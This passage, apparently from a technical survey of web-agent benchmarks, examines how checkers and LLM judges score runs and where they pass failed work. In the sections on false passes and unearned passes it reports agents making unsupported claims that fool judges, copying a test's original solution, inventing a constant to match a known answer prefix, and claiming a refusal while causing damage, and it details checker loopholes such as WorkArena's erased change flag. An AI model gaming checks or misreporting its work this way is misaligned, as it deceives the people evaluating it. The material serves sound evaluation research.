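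### What the final result leaves out

A checker that looks only at the result can't distinguish an agent that worked out an answer from one that guessed it. In WebArena-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one of the 43 tasks that depend on audio or video even though it didn't have the media tools. Kerboua and colleagues attribute this to a correct guess.

The New York checker would also miss a deleted post, as the introduction explained. Comparing the whole database before and after the run would catch the deletion, but ordinary browsing changes a database too. Sites record logins, count page views and save search histories. Someone would have to decide which changes are acceptable for each task.

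WebArena-Pro partly returns to checking actions. Its tasks have short lists of criteria, some about the outcome and others about what the agent did. In one task, the agent has to read a chat about a client meeting and create a file with the new date. The criteria include that the file exists, that it gives the right date, and that the agent viewed the chat.

That last criterion would catch an agent that made up a date and happened to be right. It is far less rigid than a recorded sequence because it doesn't prescribe the order of every click. But it could fail an agent that found the same date in the user's calendar, which may be a good way to do the task. Some of these criteria need a language model to read the record of the run, while simpler ones can use the addresses and actions in it.

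### Resets and leftovers from earlier tasks

A check on the final state assumes that the website started in the state the task's author expected. Researchers reset a WebArena site by deleting its running container and starting a new one from the original copy of the site's software and data, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

The WebArena instructions, by Zhou and colleagues, tell users to reset the environment after running all 812 tasks. According to *WorkArena*, 411 of those tasks involve changing content or settings.

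A change left over from an earlier task can affect a result in either direction. Suppose that one agent posts the New York question correctly, and that nobody resets the forum before the next agent attempts the same task. If the second agent does nothing, the latest post may still be the first agent's, and the checker could pass it. Now suppose that an earlier run has already upvoted the post that the next agent is supposed to upvote. On many forums, a second click removes the vote, so an agent that clicks without noticing will undo the result it was asked to produce. (Both cases are constructed.)

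Rate limits can also carry over between tasks. WebArena's forum restricts how often an account can post. In notes on Ecosyste.ms, Chen tells researchers to mark the test account as trusted, which lets it send 15 messages every five minutes. Without this change, posts from earlier tasks could use up the allowance and prevent a later agent from posting even a well-written question.

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues handle some of these conflicts by specifying which tasks must precede others. Their software follows that order and resets the websites before testing another agent. The order limits WebArena to two to four tasks at a time, though a laptop could otherwise run up to 20. It also works best when agents do roughly what the tasks ask. An agent that deletes the wrong software project may spoil a later task that wasn't listed as dependent on the first.

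Resetting before every task, as WebArena-Pro does, is more reliable and lets tasks run in parallel. If each reset took a minute, resetting one site before each of the 411 WebArena tasks that change something would add about seven hours. That is acceptable for a published result but inconvenient for a team that tests a new version of its agent every day.

WorkArena can't restart its website in this way because the software runs on ServiceNow's servers. WorkArena++, a harder extension with 682 tasks, creates a new user account for each task and deletes it afterwards, so if one agent hides a column in a list, the next agent still sees it. Deleting the account doesn't reset records that several accounts share. BrowserGym gives each task a `teardown` function to clean up what the run created, but an agent's unexpected change to an existing record could remain if the function doesn't cover it.

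### Fixed starting states and replayed runs

If every run starts from the same state, an agent can pass a task by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before. D'Oro and colleagues tested this with a script of about one megabyte. They recorded successful runs by a leading model and had the script repeat the same clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen:

| Benchmark | Original model | Replay script |
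|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone tasks) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone tasks with varied starting states) | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script could beat the model because it used only successful runs. Suppose that the model passes a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and that researchers record $k$ independent attempts. They obtain at least one successful recording with probability

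$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If the application always responds the same way, replaying a successful recording will succeed again. A model that passes a task 30% of the time has a $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%, chance of producing a usable recording within five attempts. The script's expected score therefore equals the model's "pass@k", the share of tasks it passes at least once in $k$ attempts.

The replayed script completes the tasks, so its passes aren't false, but they are a poor guide to how it would perform on a page it hadn't encountered. D'Oro and colleagues didn't test WebArena, but the same argument should apply there after a reset, because its tasks also have fixed starting states and Zhou and colleagues describe its transitions as deterministic.

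D'Oro and colleagues' DigiWorld makes replay much harder by varying the data, the visual design and each task's starting screen. A recorded click may then land on a different button, or on nothing. The variation also requires the developers to check that every version of a task is possible, that its data make sense, and that its starting state doesn't already satisfy the checker, which would let an agent pass by doing nothing.

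## LLM judges and benchmarks on live websites

Benchmarks on live websites can't use most of the checks described in the previous section. Their developers can't query the sites' databases, and a reference answer such as a flight price would soon be out of date. Most of these benchmarks instead use an LLM to judge each run from its record.

### Tasks that go out of date

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, the dataset of recorded tasks on real websites, and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution.

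Dates in tasks cause similar trouble. Yutori, which makes a browser agent, gives the example in its announcement *Introducing Navigator* (2025) of checking whether a restaurant has a table on 1 August 2025. The answer can change from hour to hour until that date, and afterwards the question has no answer.

Some benchmarks on live websites don't use an LLM judge. AssistantBench includes only questions whose answers don't change, which excludes finding today's cheapest flight. Mind2Web-Live checks whether the agent reached particular addresses or page elements, so a redesign can break its checks. Yutori's Navi-Bench uses small scripts that read the selected restaurant, date and time from the page while the agent works. It also fills in each task's dates when the experiment starts, so "next Wednesday" is always in the future. An LLM judge works on any site without new code, but somebody has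 to write these scripts and update them when a site changes. The first version of Navi-Bench covered only five websites.

### What a judge receives

WebArena's `fuzzy_match` compares an answer with a reference. A judge on a live website usually has no reference, so it has to work out from the evidence what the agent did and whether it completed the task.

Xue and colleagues built a judge called WebJudge for their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. It has three steps:

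1. A model reads the instruction and lists its key points, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. The model receives the instruction, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions. It writes out its reasoning, followed by "success" or "failure".

A run with $n$ screenshots therefore takes $n + 2$ calls to the model. OpenAI's agent Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots in a run, so Xue and colleagues also trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to rate them. This leaves two calls to the large model per run.

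The instructions for the last step are strict. If the user wants a price between $1,500 and $2,500 and the agent sets the filter to $2,000 to $2,500, the run fails. When a task uses a word such as "cheapest", the agent normally has to use the site's sort function, so an agent that reads three pages of prices and correctly picks the lowest could fail too. But an empty list of results counts as a success if the agent applied the right filters.

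Other judges receive different evidence:

| Judge | Screenshots | Actions | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last 30 if there are too many | No | Yes |
| WebJudge | Those it rates as relevant | Yes | No |
| Universal Verifier | The most relevant for each criterion | Yes | Yes |

Showing an LLM judge the agent's final answer can mislead it, because agents sometimes claim things that never happened. Xue and colleagues found that such claims were a main reason why WebVoyager's judge passed failed runs. Under the rules of OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, which the benchmark's developers maintain, researchers should leave the answer out. But without it, WebJudge cannot detect when an agent opens the right product page and then gives the user the wrong price.

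The Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, keeps the agent's answer and checks it against the screenshots. It writes its criteria before reading anything about the run, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then scores the run with and without the screenshots, because a difference between the scores can reveal an unsupported claim. It also scores the agent's work separately from the outcome, so an agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page can earn full marks for its work even though the task counts as a failure.

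Of the runs that people had labelled as failures, WebVoyager's judge passed at least 45%, WebJudge at least 22%, and the Universal Verifier 1–8%. The Universal Verifier uses a more recent model, GPT-5.2, although Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to its design. They revised it over 32 experiments by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so it may do less well on other kinds of runs.

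### Precision and recall on AgentRewardBench

Two measures show how a judge or other checker tends to go wrong:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct passes}}{\text{correct passes} + \text{false passes}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct passes}}{\text{correct passes} + \text{false fails}}$$

Precision is the share of passed runs that actually succeeded, so false passes lower it. Recall is the share of successful runs that the checker passed, so false fails lower it. A checker can get perfect recall by passing every run, or perfect precision by passing only one run that obviously succeeded.

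AgentRewardBench, released in 2025, compares the verdicts of LLM judges and rule-based checkers with expert labels. According to Rosset and colleagues, it has 1,302 runs by four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The runs come from WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++. The experts agreed with each other 89.3% of the time, so even a perfect judge would disagree with some of their labels. The benchmark includes a simple judge that decides in one model call whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or repeated actions without making progress.

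The highest precision of any LLM judge in the original test was 69.8%, by GPT-4o with an accessibility tree, while the benchmarks' own rules reached 83.8%. The rules' precision was 100% on WorkArena but 25% on AssistantBench, which scores an answer by how many words it shares with the reference.

The rules had much lower recall. For WebArena, the precision and success rates that Xue and colleagues list correspond to the following counts over 310 runs, of which the experts considered 119 successful:

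| Checker | False passes | False fails | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena's rules | 17 | 55 | 79.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 45 | 13 | 70.2% | 89.1% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 37 | 21 | 72.6% | 82.4% |
| WebJudge-7B | 25 | 33 | 77.5% | 72.3% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 16 | 50 | 81.2% | 58.0% |

WebArena's rules missed almost half of the successful runs. The rules identified 58.2% of successful runs on VisualWebArena and 38.5% on WorkArena++, compared with 86.1% and 55.8% for GPT-4o with the accessibility tree. A team that wants to train an agent on successful runs might still prefer the rules, because losing some good examples does less harm than teaching the agent mistakes from failed runs marked as successful.

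Changing WebJudge's model from GPT-4o to o4-mini made the judge stricter. The change removed 21 false passes but added 29 false fails, so total errors rose from 58 to 66.

These agents and judges are now old. WebJudge with o4-mini, a model from April 2025, reached 82.0% precision across the five benchmarks, well above the original judges. Current models may judge the same runs even more precisely, but current agents' failures may be less obvious and so harder to judge.

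### WebVoyager's published scores

WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 websites, and several companies have used it to advertise their agents. In the original test, its first judge, built on GPT-4V, agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks. Xue and colleagues later tested the same method with GPT-4o on runs by newer agents and found 73.9% agreement. Agreement fell as runs got longer, because the judge had to find the relevant evidence among too many screenshots.

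The scores are also hard to compare. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two annotators audit all 643 tasks and then looked at how developers had used them. One task asks the agent to "book" a hotel in Paris, although its author apparently only wanted the agent to find one. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of them now in the past. Developers have moved these dates forward by different amounts, which changes the difficulty because an agent may have to click through eight months of a calendar instead of one. About 15% of the tasks barely need a browser because a model probably already knows the answer, such as the men's 100 metres world record.

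Akkil and colleagues found that developers removed different tasks and judged the rest in different ways:

| Agent | Tasks removed | How the developers judged runs | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | None | One person per task | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 3 | Automatic judge, then people checked every run | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | Automatic judge | 85.8% |
| Operator | Unknown number | Unknown | 87% |
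| Browser Use | 55 | Automatic judge, then people checked failures and unclear runs | 89% |

Browser Use's procedure could correct false fails but not false passes, so checking the results by hand could only raise its score. Gan and colleagues' review of failed WebArena runs had the same limitation. Skyvern also made some tasks easier, for example by changing a request for a recipe with five stars to one with at least 4.5 stars.

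Akkil and colleagues then produced a revised benchmark of 535 tasks. Each task names the website the agent must use, and a script sets the dates a fixed number of days ahead. People may step in only for CAPTCHAs, and the agent may retry only if an outside problem, such as a website outage, caused the failure. Two reviewers judged every run using written criteria and agreed 95.9% of the time.

Under these rules, Operator succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, 18.4 points below the 87% OpenAI reported. Its results ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. Akkil and colleagues had also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and failed any run that used the wrong website, so we can't attribute the whole drop to more careful judging. Several of them work for Emergence AI, which develops a competing agent, Agent-E. But OpenAI didn't disclose how it judged its runs or which tasks it removed, so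 nobody can reconstruct its figure to find out why the two results differ.

### Online-Mind2Web and its judge

Xue and colleagues also suspected that WebVoyager was too easy. They wrote a simple agent that searches Google, opens one result and looks for the answer there. It succeeded on 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. The new benchmark's 300 tasks start on a specified website, and the researchers told agents not to use Google.

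People then judged six agents on all 300 tasks. Operator succeeded on 61.3%, compared with its reported 87% on WebVoyager, and Browser Use succeeded on 30.0%, compared with its reported 89%. A score near 90% on WebVoyager was therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do on a wider range of websites, though the original claims could still be accurate because the tasks differ.

The human verdicts also provide a test of WebJudge. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled disagreements. With o4-mini as its model, WebJudge agreed with them on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 points. The agreement and success rates for each agent also make it possible to calculate the two kinds of error:

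| Agent | Success (people) | Success (WebJudge) | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 21 | 23 |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 19 | 22 |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 12 | 27 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 13 | 40 |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 20 | 29 |

WebJudge misjudged 44 of the 300 runs by SeeAct, an agent from early 2024, but its overall score for the agent was almost exactly right because the wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancelled out. Agreement rates can also be misleading when most runs fail. A judge that marked every SeeAct run as a failure would agree with people 69.3% of the time.

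### Scores near 100%

The human-judged scores have since risen a great deal. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) reports 97.3%, confirmed by the benchmark's developers and by Careerflow, a company that reviews runs for a fee. Yutori itself had estimated 94.5%. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists another agent, Hark Handoff, at 97.67%. It failed seven of the 300 tasks, all seven of medium difficulty.

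With agents this good, false fails become the main problem for a judge. If an agent truly succeeds on a share $p$ of tasks, and the judge has recall $R$ and passes a share $F$ of failed runs, it will report a success rate of

$$pR + (1-p)F.$$

WebJudge passed 155 of Operator's 184 successful runs, or about 84%, and about 17% of its failed runs. A judge with the same error rates would give an agent that succeeds on 97.3% of tasks a score of only about 82%. That agent would also be hard to distinguish from one that succeeds on 95%, since their expected scores would be less than two points apart.

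Yutori's earlier announcement shows that the gap can be large. Human evaluators gave its first Navigator agent 78.7%, while WebJudge gave it 64.7%. Human evaluators also scored Claude 4.0 above Claude 4.5 (61.0% against 55.0%), while WebJudge scored Claude 4.5 higher (59.3% against 47.7%). However, the human scores for the Claude models came from Google and the WebJudge scores from Yutori's own tests, so the agents may also have behaved differently.

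OpenAI's 92.8% score for GPT-5.4 is on the leaderboard's automatic track, and Yutori notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how it judged the runs, so the score isn't directly comparable with Navigator's 97.3%. Careerflow now describes human evaluation as the benchmark's primary measure and charges $3,500 to review a full set of runs. That is affordable for a product launch but not for testing every small change to an agent.

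### WebArena-Pro's sequence of graders

LLM judges can also supplement database checks on self-hosted websites. Kerboua and colleagues combine the two in WebArena-Pro to grade agents on each task's rubric of action and outcome criteria.

The researchers link criteria that depend on each other. If the agent never created a required file, for example, a criterion about the file's contents fails automatically. A task counts as a success only if every criterion passes, so these links can't change the success rate, only the partial score, which is the share of criteria that passed. Of the 633 failed runs by coding agents, 375 earned some partial credit.

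Kerboua and colleagues use three kinds of graders:

- A deterministic grader queries the website's stored data or looks for required text in the agent's answer.
- A heuristic grader looks for patterns in the addresses the agent visited and the actions it took.
- An LLM judge reads the criterion and the record of the run.

If a criterion has one unambiguous result, such as an exact name, only the deterministic grader checks it. Otherwise the graders check it in the order above, and the criterion counts as satisfied as soon as one of them passes it.

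If this sequence graded the content of the two constructed posts about cars in New York from the previous section, a text check would reject "Do I need a car there, or will the subway be enough?", but the LLM judge could recognise it as the right question and pass it. The post about selling a car would pass the text check because it contains "a car in NYC", so it would never reach the LLM judge. The sequence can therefore correct an early grader's false fail but not its false pass.

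Suppose that grader $i$ wrongly passes an unmet criterion with probability $f_i$ and wrongly rejects a satisfied one with probability $m_i$. If their errors are independent, the full sequence has these error rates:

$$P(\text{false pass}) = 1 - \prod_i (1-f_i), \qquad P(\text{false fail}) = \prod_i m_i$$

In an invented example, the three graders wrongly pass 2%, 5% and 10% of unmet criteria and wrongly reject 40%, 30% and 10% of satisfied ones. If their errors are independent, the sequence has a false-fail rate of 1.2% and a false-pass rate of 16.2%, compared with 10% for both for the LLM judge alone. Real graders probably make some of the same mistakes, so the drop in false fails and the rise in false passes would both be smaller. Requiring every criterion to pass gives some protection when a run misses two criteria, because both must be wrongly passed for the run to succeed, but none when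 it misses only one.

Kerboua and colleagues chose a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, as the judge, partly because anyone can keep using the same version. They tested it against human labels of the criteria for 300 runs, 50 from each of six agents. The judge agreed with 89.5% of the labels, nearly as many as two more expensive models (90.5% and 90.6%).

The 89.5% agreement is for single criteria, and the tasks in the test had about 2.6 criteria each. If the judge decided all of them and its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right in about $0.895^{2.6}$, or 75%, of runs. The verdict on the whole task would be right somewhat more often, because wrongly passing one criterion doesn't change the verdict if the judge correctly fails another. The deterministic graders should also help with the clearest cases. Kerboua and colleagues report agreement only for the judge, so the accuracy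 of the graders and judge together is unknown.

Agreement also varied by agent, from 96.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 83.1% for both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The judge also used Qwen 3.6 27B, so it was grading runs by its own model. With about 130 criteria per agent, chance could explain part of this range. The test didn't include runs by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which have the benchmark's two highest scores.

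## When a run passes without completing the task

Most false passes can happen without the agent cheating. An agent may list several possible answers because it is unsure, give up on a hard task or create the same record twice, and still pass if the checker has no rule against it. An agent that deliberately exploits the checker can get the same result, so a false pass reveals a weakness in the checker but not what the agent intended.

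### Right words among wrong ones

With WebArena's `must_include` check, extra text can never turn a pass into a fail. If answer $b$ contains the whole of answer $a$, then

$$a \text{ passes} \implies b \text{ passes}.$$

An agent that can't decide between three customers has the best chance of passing if it names all three, although the user wanted one.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten benchmarks, including WebArena, against their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They found that WebArena's substring check ignores irrelevant content, so an agent could pass by copying out everything on a website. The check also ignores negation, so the made-up answer "It isn't Sean Miller, and sean@gmail.com is the wrong address" would pass the task that asks whose phone number the user has.

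The researchers tested such dumping on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations that also searches answers for required text. An agent that output all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% and 6.0%, so the dumped text added only 2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.6 on retail tasks.

*LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual web benchmark, makes hedging riskier. Its checker looks for the expected value but also rejects any answer containing an alternative that its developers have excluded. If they exclude the names of other customers, an answer that lists every customer will fail. But an answer can still pass if it includes both the expected value and a wrong one the developers didn't anticipate.

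### A wrong travel time

One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53, and that the LLM judge accepted this as correct.

The agent didn't state a total, so the judge had to add the two times before comparing the sum with the reference. The judge may have skipped the addition, or it may have accepted the answer because it covered both parts of the journey. The total is only ten minutes off, which makes this a harder case than the random durations in Zhou and colleagues' test of GPT-4.

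Zhu and colleagues estimate that flaws in how WebArena checks answers inflate agents' scores by 1.4–5.2%. They don't specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the score. For an agent with a reported score of 50%, the upper figure would imply a corrected score of 44.8% if it means percentage points, or about 47.5% if it means a proportion.

Their criticism of the judge is also inconsistent. Their summary of findings faults WebArena for using an LLM judge without validating it, but their item-by-item assessment credits WebArena with testing the judge's accuracy. The travel-time case shows that the judge can be wrong, but one example can't show how often it is.

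### Credit for giving up

Some of WebArena's tasks are impossible. One asks for the online shop's contact number, which the website doesn't provide. The task tests whether an agent will report that the information is missing instead of inventing it, so the expected answer is "N/A" or an equivalent. But an agent that never looked for the number could give the same answer.

The results Zhou and colleagues published imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are of this kind. With the prompt that told it to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 succeeded on 77.78% of the impossible tasks, 8.63% of the achievable ones and 11.70% overall. These percentages match the following counts:

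$$\frac{28}{36} = 77.78\%, \qquad \frac{67}{776} = 8.63\%, \qquad \frac{28 + 67}{812} = 11.70\%$$

An agent that always answered "N/A" would therefore pass 36 tasks and score 4.4%. Zhu and colleagues report the same score for an agent that does nothing, because the LLM judge accepts an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A". A run that crashed before opening a page could pass the same way.

The same calculation gives the sources of the other models' passes. All the models in this table reasoned step by step before acting, and "hint" refers to the instruction to stop if a task seems impossible:

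| Agent | Hint | Passes on 36 impossible tasks | Passes on 776 achievable tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "N/A" | – | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| text-bison-001 | Yes | 10 | 31 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 21 | 50 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 28 | 67 | 95 |
| GPT-4 | No | 16 | 101 | 117 |

Google's text-bison-001 passed only five more tasks than an agent that always gives up. The hint raised GPT-3.5's passes from 50 to 71, but 18 of the 21 extra passes were on impossible tasks. With the hint, GPT-4 passed 12 more impossible tasks and 34 fewer achievable ones.

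With the hint, 28 of GPT-4's 95 passes came from impossible tasks, but these are weak evidence that it could recognise one, because it also wrongly called about 426 achievable tasks impossible (the 54.9% mentioned in the introduction). If it had called tasks impossible at that rate regardless of their content, it would still have passed about 20 of the 36 impossible tasks. Its 28 passes suggest some ability to tell impossible tasks from achievable ones, but most of them could have come from a general tendency to give up.

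None of this suggests gaming, because GPT-4 was following its prompt, although too readily.

The problem is much larger on τ-bench, where the airline tasks include requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For many of these requests, the checker requires only that the database stay the same, which is why an agent that did nothing scored 38%. A GPT-4o agent that tried to help the customers scored about 35%.

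This effect matters less at today's WebArena scores, because the 36 tasks can contribute at most 4.4 points to a score such as Claude Opus 4.6's 68.0%. The tasks could still affect a comparison between two agents a few points apart. Newer benchmarks still include such tasks, and *LoWAgent* also uses "N/A" as the expected answer.

### Changes the checker doesn't look for

Agents can also do what the user asked and then change something else. A checker that reads only the requested field will pass the run, as it would with the deleted post on WebArena's forum.

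*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) compared the full database before and after each run of a task on workplace IT records. Three models caused 20 damaging changes. In 18 of them, the agent left the record's status alone but edited another part, such as its description, closing notes or implementation plan. The benchmark's checker marked all 18 runs as successes. Such changes might be harmless in another run, by the same agent or a different one, but the checker could not detect the difference.

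An agent can also claim to have refused a task during which it caused damage. The same study found this in one of DeepSeek-V3.2's four damaging runs. A judge that read only the transcript could mistake such a run for a safe refusal.

In another case, from *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a user asked for one problem record and the agent created two, numbered PRB0040003 and PRB0040004. The run passed because the checker tested whether a matching record existed. In an office, the duplicate might lead two people to start work on the same fault.

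### Extra fields in WorkArena forms

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) found that WorkArena's safeguard against unrequested changes often fails. Besides checking the requested fields, the form checker relies on a script in the page that sets a flag when any other field changes. If the flag is set, the checker fails the run. But the flag exists only in the open page, and submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases it.

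Abrich wrote scripts that filled in a form correctly and also changed one field the task hadn't mentioned. He then read the saved record separately to confirm the change. When he called the checker once, after submission, it passed all 36 of the altered runs he could validate. Another 48 planned comparisons gave no usable result, mostly because a test configuration changed between runs or the extra field was hidden or locked.

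BrowserGym normally calls the checker after every step, which gives it a chance to read the flag before submission. Abrich tested this with 12 fields, and the result depended on the type of field and the order in which his script filled them:

| Unrequested field | When the script filled it | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | First | 12 | All failed |
| Drop-down menu | Last | 4 | All failed |
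| Text or link to another record | Last | 8 | All passed |

The likely explanation is that browsers report a drop-down selection immediately but report typed text only when the cursor leaves the field. If the script filled the text field first, moving to the next field set the flag, and the checker read it in time. If it filled the text field last, the cursor didn't leave until the script clicked Submit, and the new page then erased the flag.

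Abrich made a copy of the checker that stored the flag outside the page. This copy rejected all 12 altered runs and accepted all 12 correct ones, which supports this explanation. An agent that fills the last field and submits the form in a single step would avoid the intermediate check, whatever the field's type.

The safeguard protects against changes within the form, but the checker for WorkArena's task of deleting a record may accept a run that also deletes unrelated records. Abrich cites a public report of this problem, which is based on reading the code rather than running it.

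He found a similar problem in AppWorld, where agents use simulated everyday apps through programming interfaces rather than a browser. One task asks the agent to request money from three colleagues who haven't paid their share of a dinner. If the agent sends one of the requests twice, the tests still pass, because they match requests to colleagues by name and don't count the requests. In all, six runs passed with a duplicate change, across two groups of three similar tasks.

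The checkers were much better at detecting missing or incorrect work. Abrich also introduced omissions and incorrect values into 261 runs on the two benchmarks. The checkers rejected 252. The other nine were correct because the field he left out already had the right value by default. But he chose his edits after reading the checkers' code, so these results show where the checkers have gaps, not how often agents encounter them.

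Replacing the rules with an LLM judge may not close these gaps. Abrich cites results from AgentHorizon, which tests judges on long computer tasks and includes 232 runs with harmful side effects. The judge that did best on these runs, GPT-5.5 in Codex, identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of them.

### Correct answers from outside the task

A run can also end with the right answer even though the agent didn't do the task. The agent may have guessed, as Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently did about a WebArena-Pro video it couldn't watch, or it may have remembered a fact from training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that an agent could pass nearly all of WebArena's 812 tasks without doing them because it could access the reference answers. Repairs prevented this within three rounds.

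Whether an agent used such a route on purpose is a separate question. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks, mainly of programming and tool use. They call a pass "unearned" if the run didn't demonstrate the ability the task was meant to test. Unearned passes are a broader category than false passes, since a copied programming solution may work perfectly.

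They treat an unearned pass as a violation only if the record contains evidence of three things:

- **Mechanism:** the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** it knowingly chose to do so, unless the act was deceptive in itself.
- **Relevance to the grade:** the act affected the result, or the agent meant it to.

One agent met all three conditions when it had to write a software test. It found the original project's version of the test online, asked for the source word for word, and reproduced details from it. On another task, an agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer, a long code it was supposed to compute. It invented a constant that produced a code with the same beginning, and submitted that.

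Other unearned passes lacked such evidence. In one, an agent wrote the seven tests a task asked for but put them in a new file instead of the required one. In another, an agent opened an article listing works of art and received only the introduction. It still stated that a work was number 17 on the list and that the article said so directly. The agent probably made this up, but nothing in the record shows it was trying to exploit a weakness in the grading.

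The second case could easily occur on a website. An agent might open an order page whose details fail to load, then state a plausible delivery date that happens to match the reference answer. To call this gaming, a reviewer would need evidence that the agent knew the date was unsupported and expected the checker to accept it.

The balance between the two kinds of unearned pass varied widely. Luo and colleagues found 196 tasks with violations and 117 with other unearned passes, counting each task once for each model that passed it. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed 104 tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex had 2 violations and 29 other unearned passes, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 71 violations and 2 other unearned passes.

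Later models had much lower violation rates on that benchmark. GPT-6 Astra had no violations among its 96 passed tasks. Among the tasks used to compare Anthropic's models, the violation rate fell from 73% for Claude Fable 5 to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to better behavior, because the runs may also have differed in whether the agent could reach the internet or the project's history, where many agents had found a solution to copy.

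Intent is also hard to judge from a record. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 passing runs. They agreed on 34 when deciding only whether the pass was earned, but on just 31 when they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes. The same researcher was stricter in every disagreement. The automated judges matched the researchers' labels on all 31 agreed runs, but that is little evidence of how well they judge ambiguous ones.

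### How often ordinary runs pass wrongly

There are few estimates of how often ordinary runs on web benchmarks pass without completing the task, because auditors usually start with failures. The audits by Dong and colleagues and by Gan and colleagues both started there, so neither could find a false pass. Agent developers also have much more reason to contest a failure than a pass.

The most direct evidence comes from AgentRewardBench, where about a fifth of the runs that passed under WebArena's rules were false passes, compared with none under WorkArena's. The WorkArena result is compatible with Abrich's. The loophole he describes produces a false pass only if an agent fills in a field nobody mentioned, which may be rare, and human reviewers could also miss such a change.

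Other benchmarks give a mixed picture:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Released AppWorld runs that requested a payment | None of the 89 passing runs repeated a request |
| Newer AppWorld runs on four tasks with duplicate loopholes | None of the 13 passing runs exploited them, but one also started playing music |
| Office tasks by an agent working from a terminal | One of 200 runs passed despite a duplicate record |
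| Tool-use tasks on MCP Atlas, totalled over six models | 61 of 1,937 passed tasks (3.1%) had an unearned pass |

The first two results come from Abrich, the third from *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, and the last from Luo and colleagues' figures. In the released AppWorld runs, agents repeated payment requests 29 times, but all of those runs failed. In nine cases, the run failed because a test required exactly one new request. On MCP Atlas, where agents look up information through external services, 52 of the 61 unearned passes lacked evidence of deliberate exploitation.

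Audits of the same benchmark can also disagree. According to Abrich, one study checked 220 successful AppWorld runs against the saved evidence and found all consistent with success, while another graded runs more often along the way and reclassified 17 of 142 published successes as failures. An audit of the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified, described in the next section, found no false passes.

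Unintended changes are especially hard to count for browser agents. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* left its web agent out of the comparison because a click that submits a form looks the same in the record as one that opens a menu.

The share of passes that are false also depends on how good the agent is. In the previous section's notation, where $p$ is the agent's true success rate, $R$ the checker's recall and $F$ the share of failed runs it passes,

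$$\text{share of passes that are false} = \frac{(1-p)F}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

With the AgentRewardBench rates for WebArena's rules ($R$ about 54%, $F$ about 9%), about 60% of the passes would be false for an agent that succeeds on 10% of tasks, but only about 7% for one that succeeds on 70%. False passes therefore probably distorted the low scores of 2023 more than they distort the high scores of 2026. The calculation assumes that the checker's error rates are the same for all agents. This may understate the share of false passes for strong agents, because their failed runs are more likely to be nearly right, and the checker is more likely to pass a nearly right answer by mistake.

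## When a correct run is marked as failed

A false fail happens when a checker rejects an outcome that completes the task. Let $C$ be the set of outcomes that complete a task, and $A$ the set its checker accepts. Outcomes in $A$ but not $C$ are false passes, and outcomes in $C$ but not $A$ are false fails.

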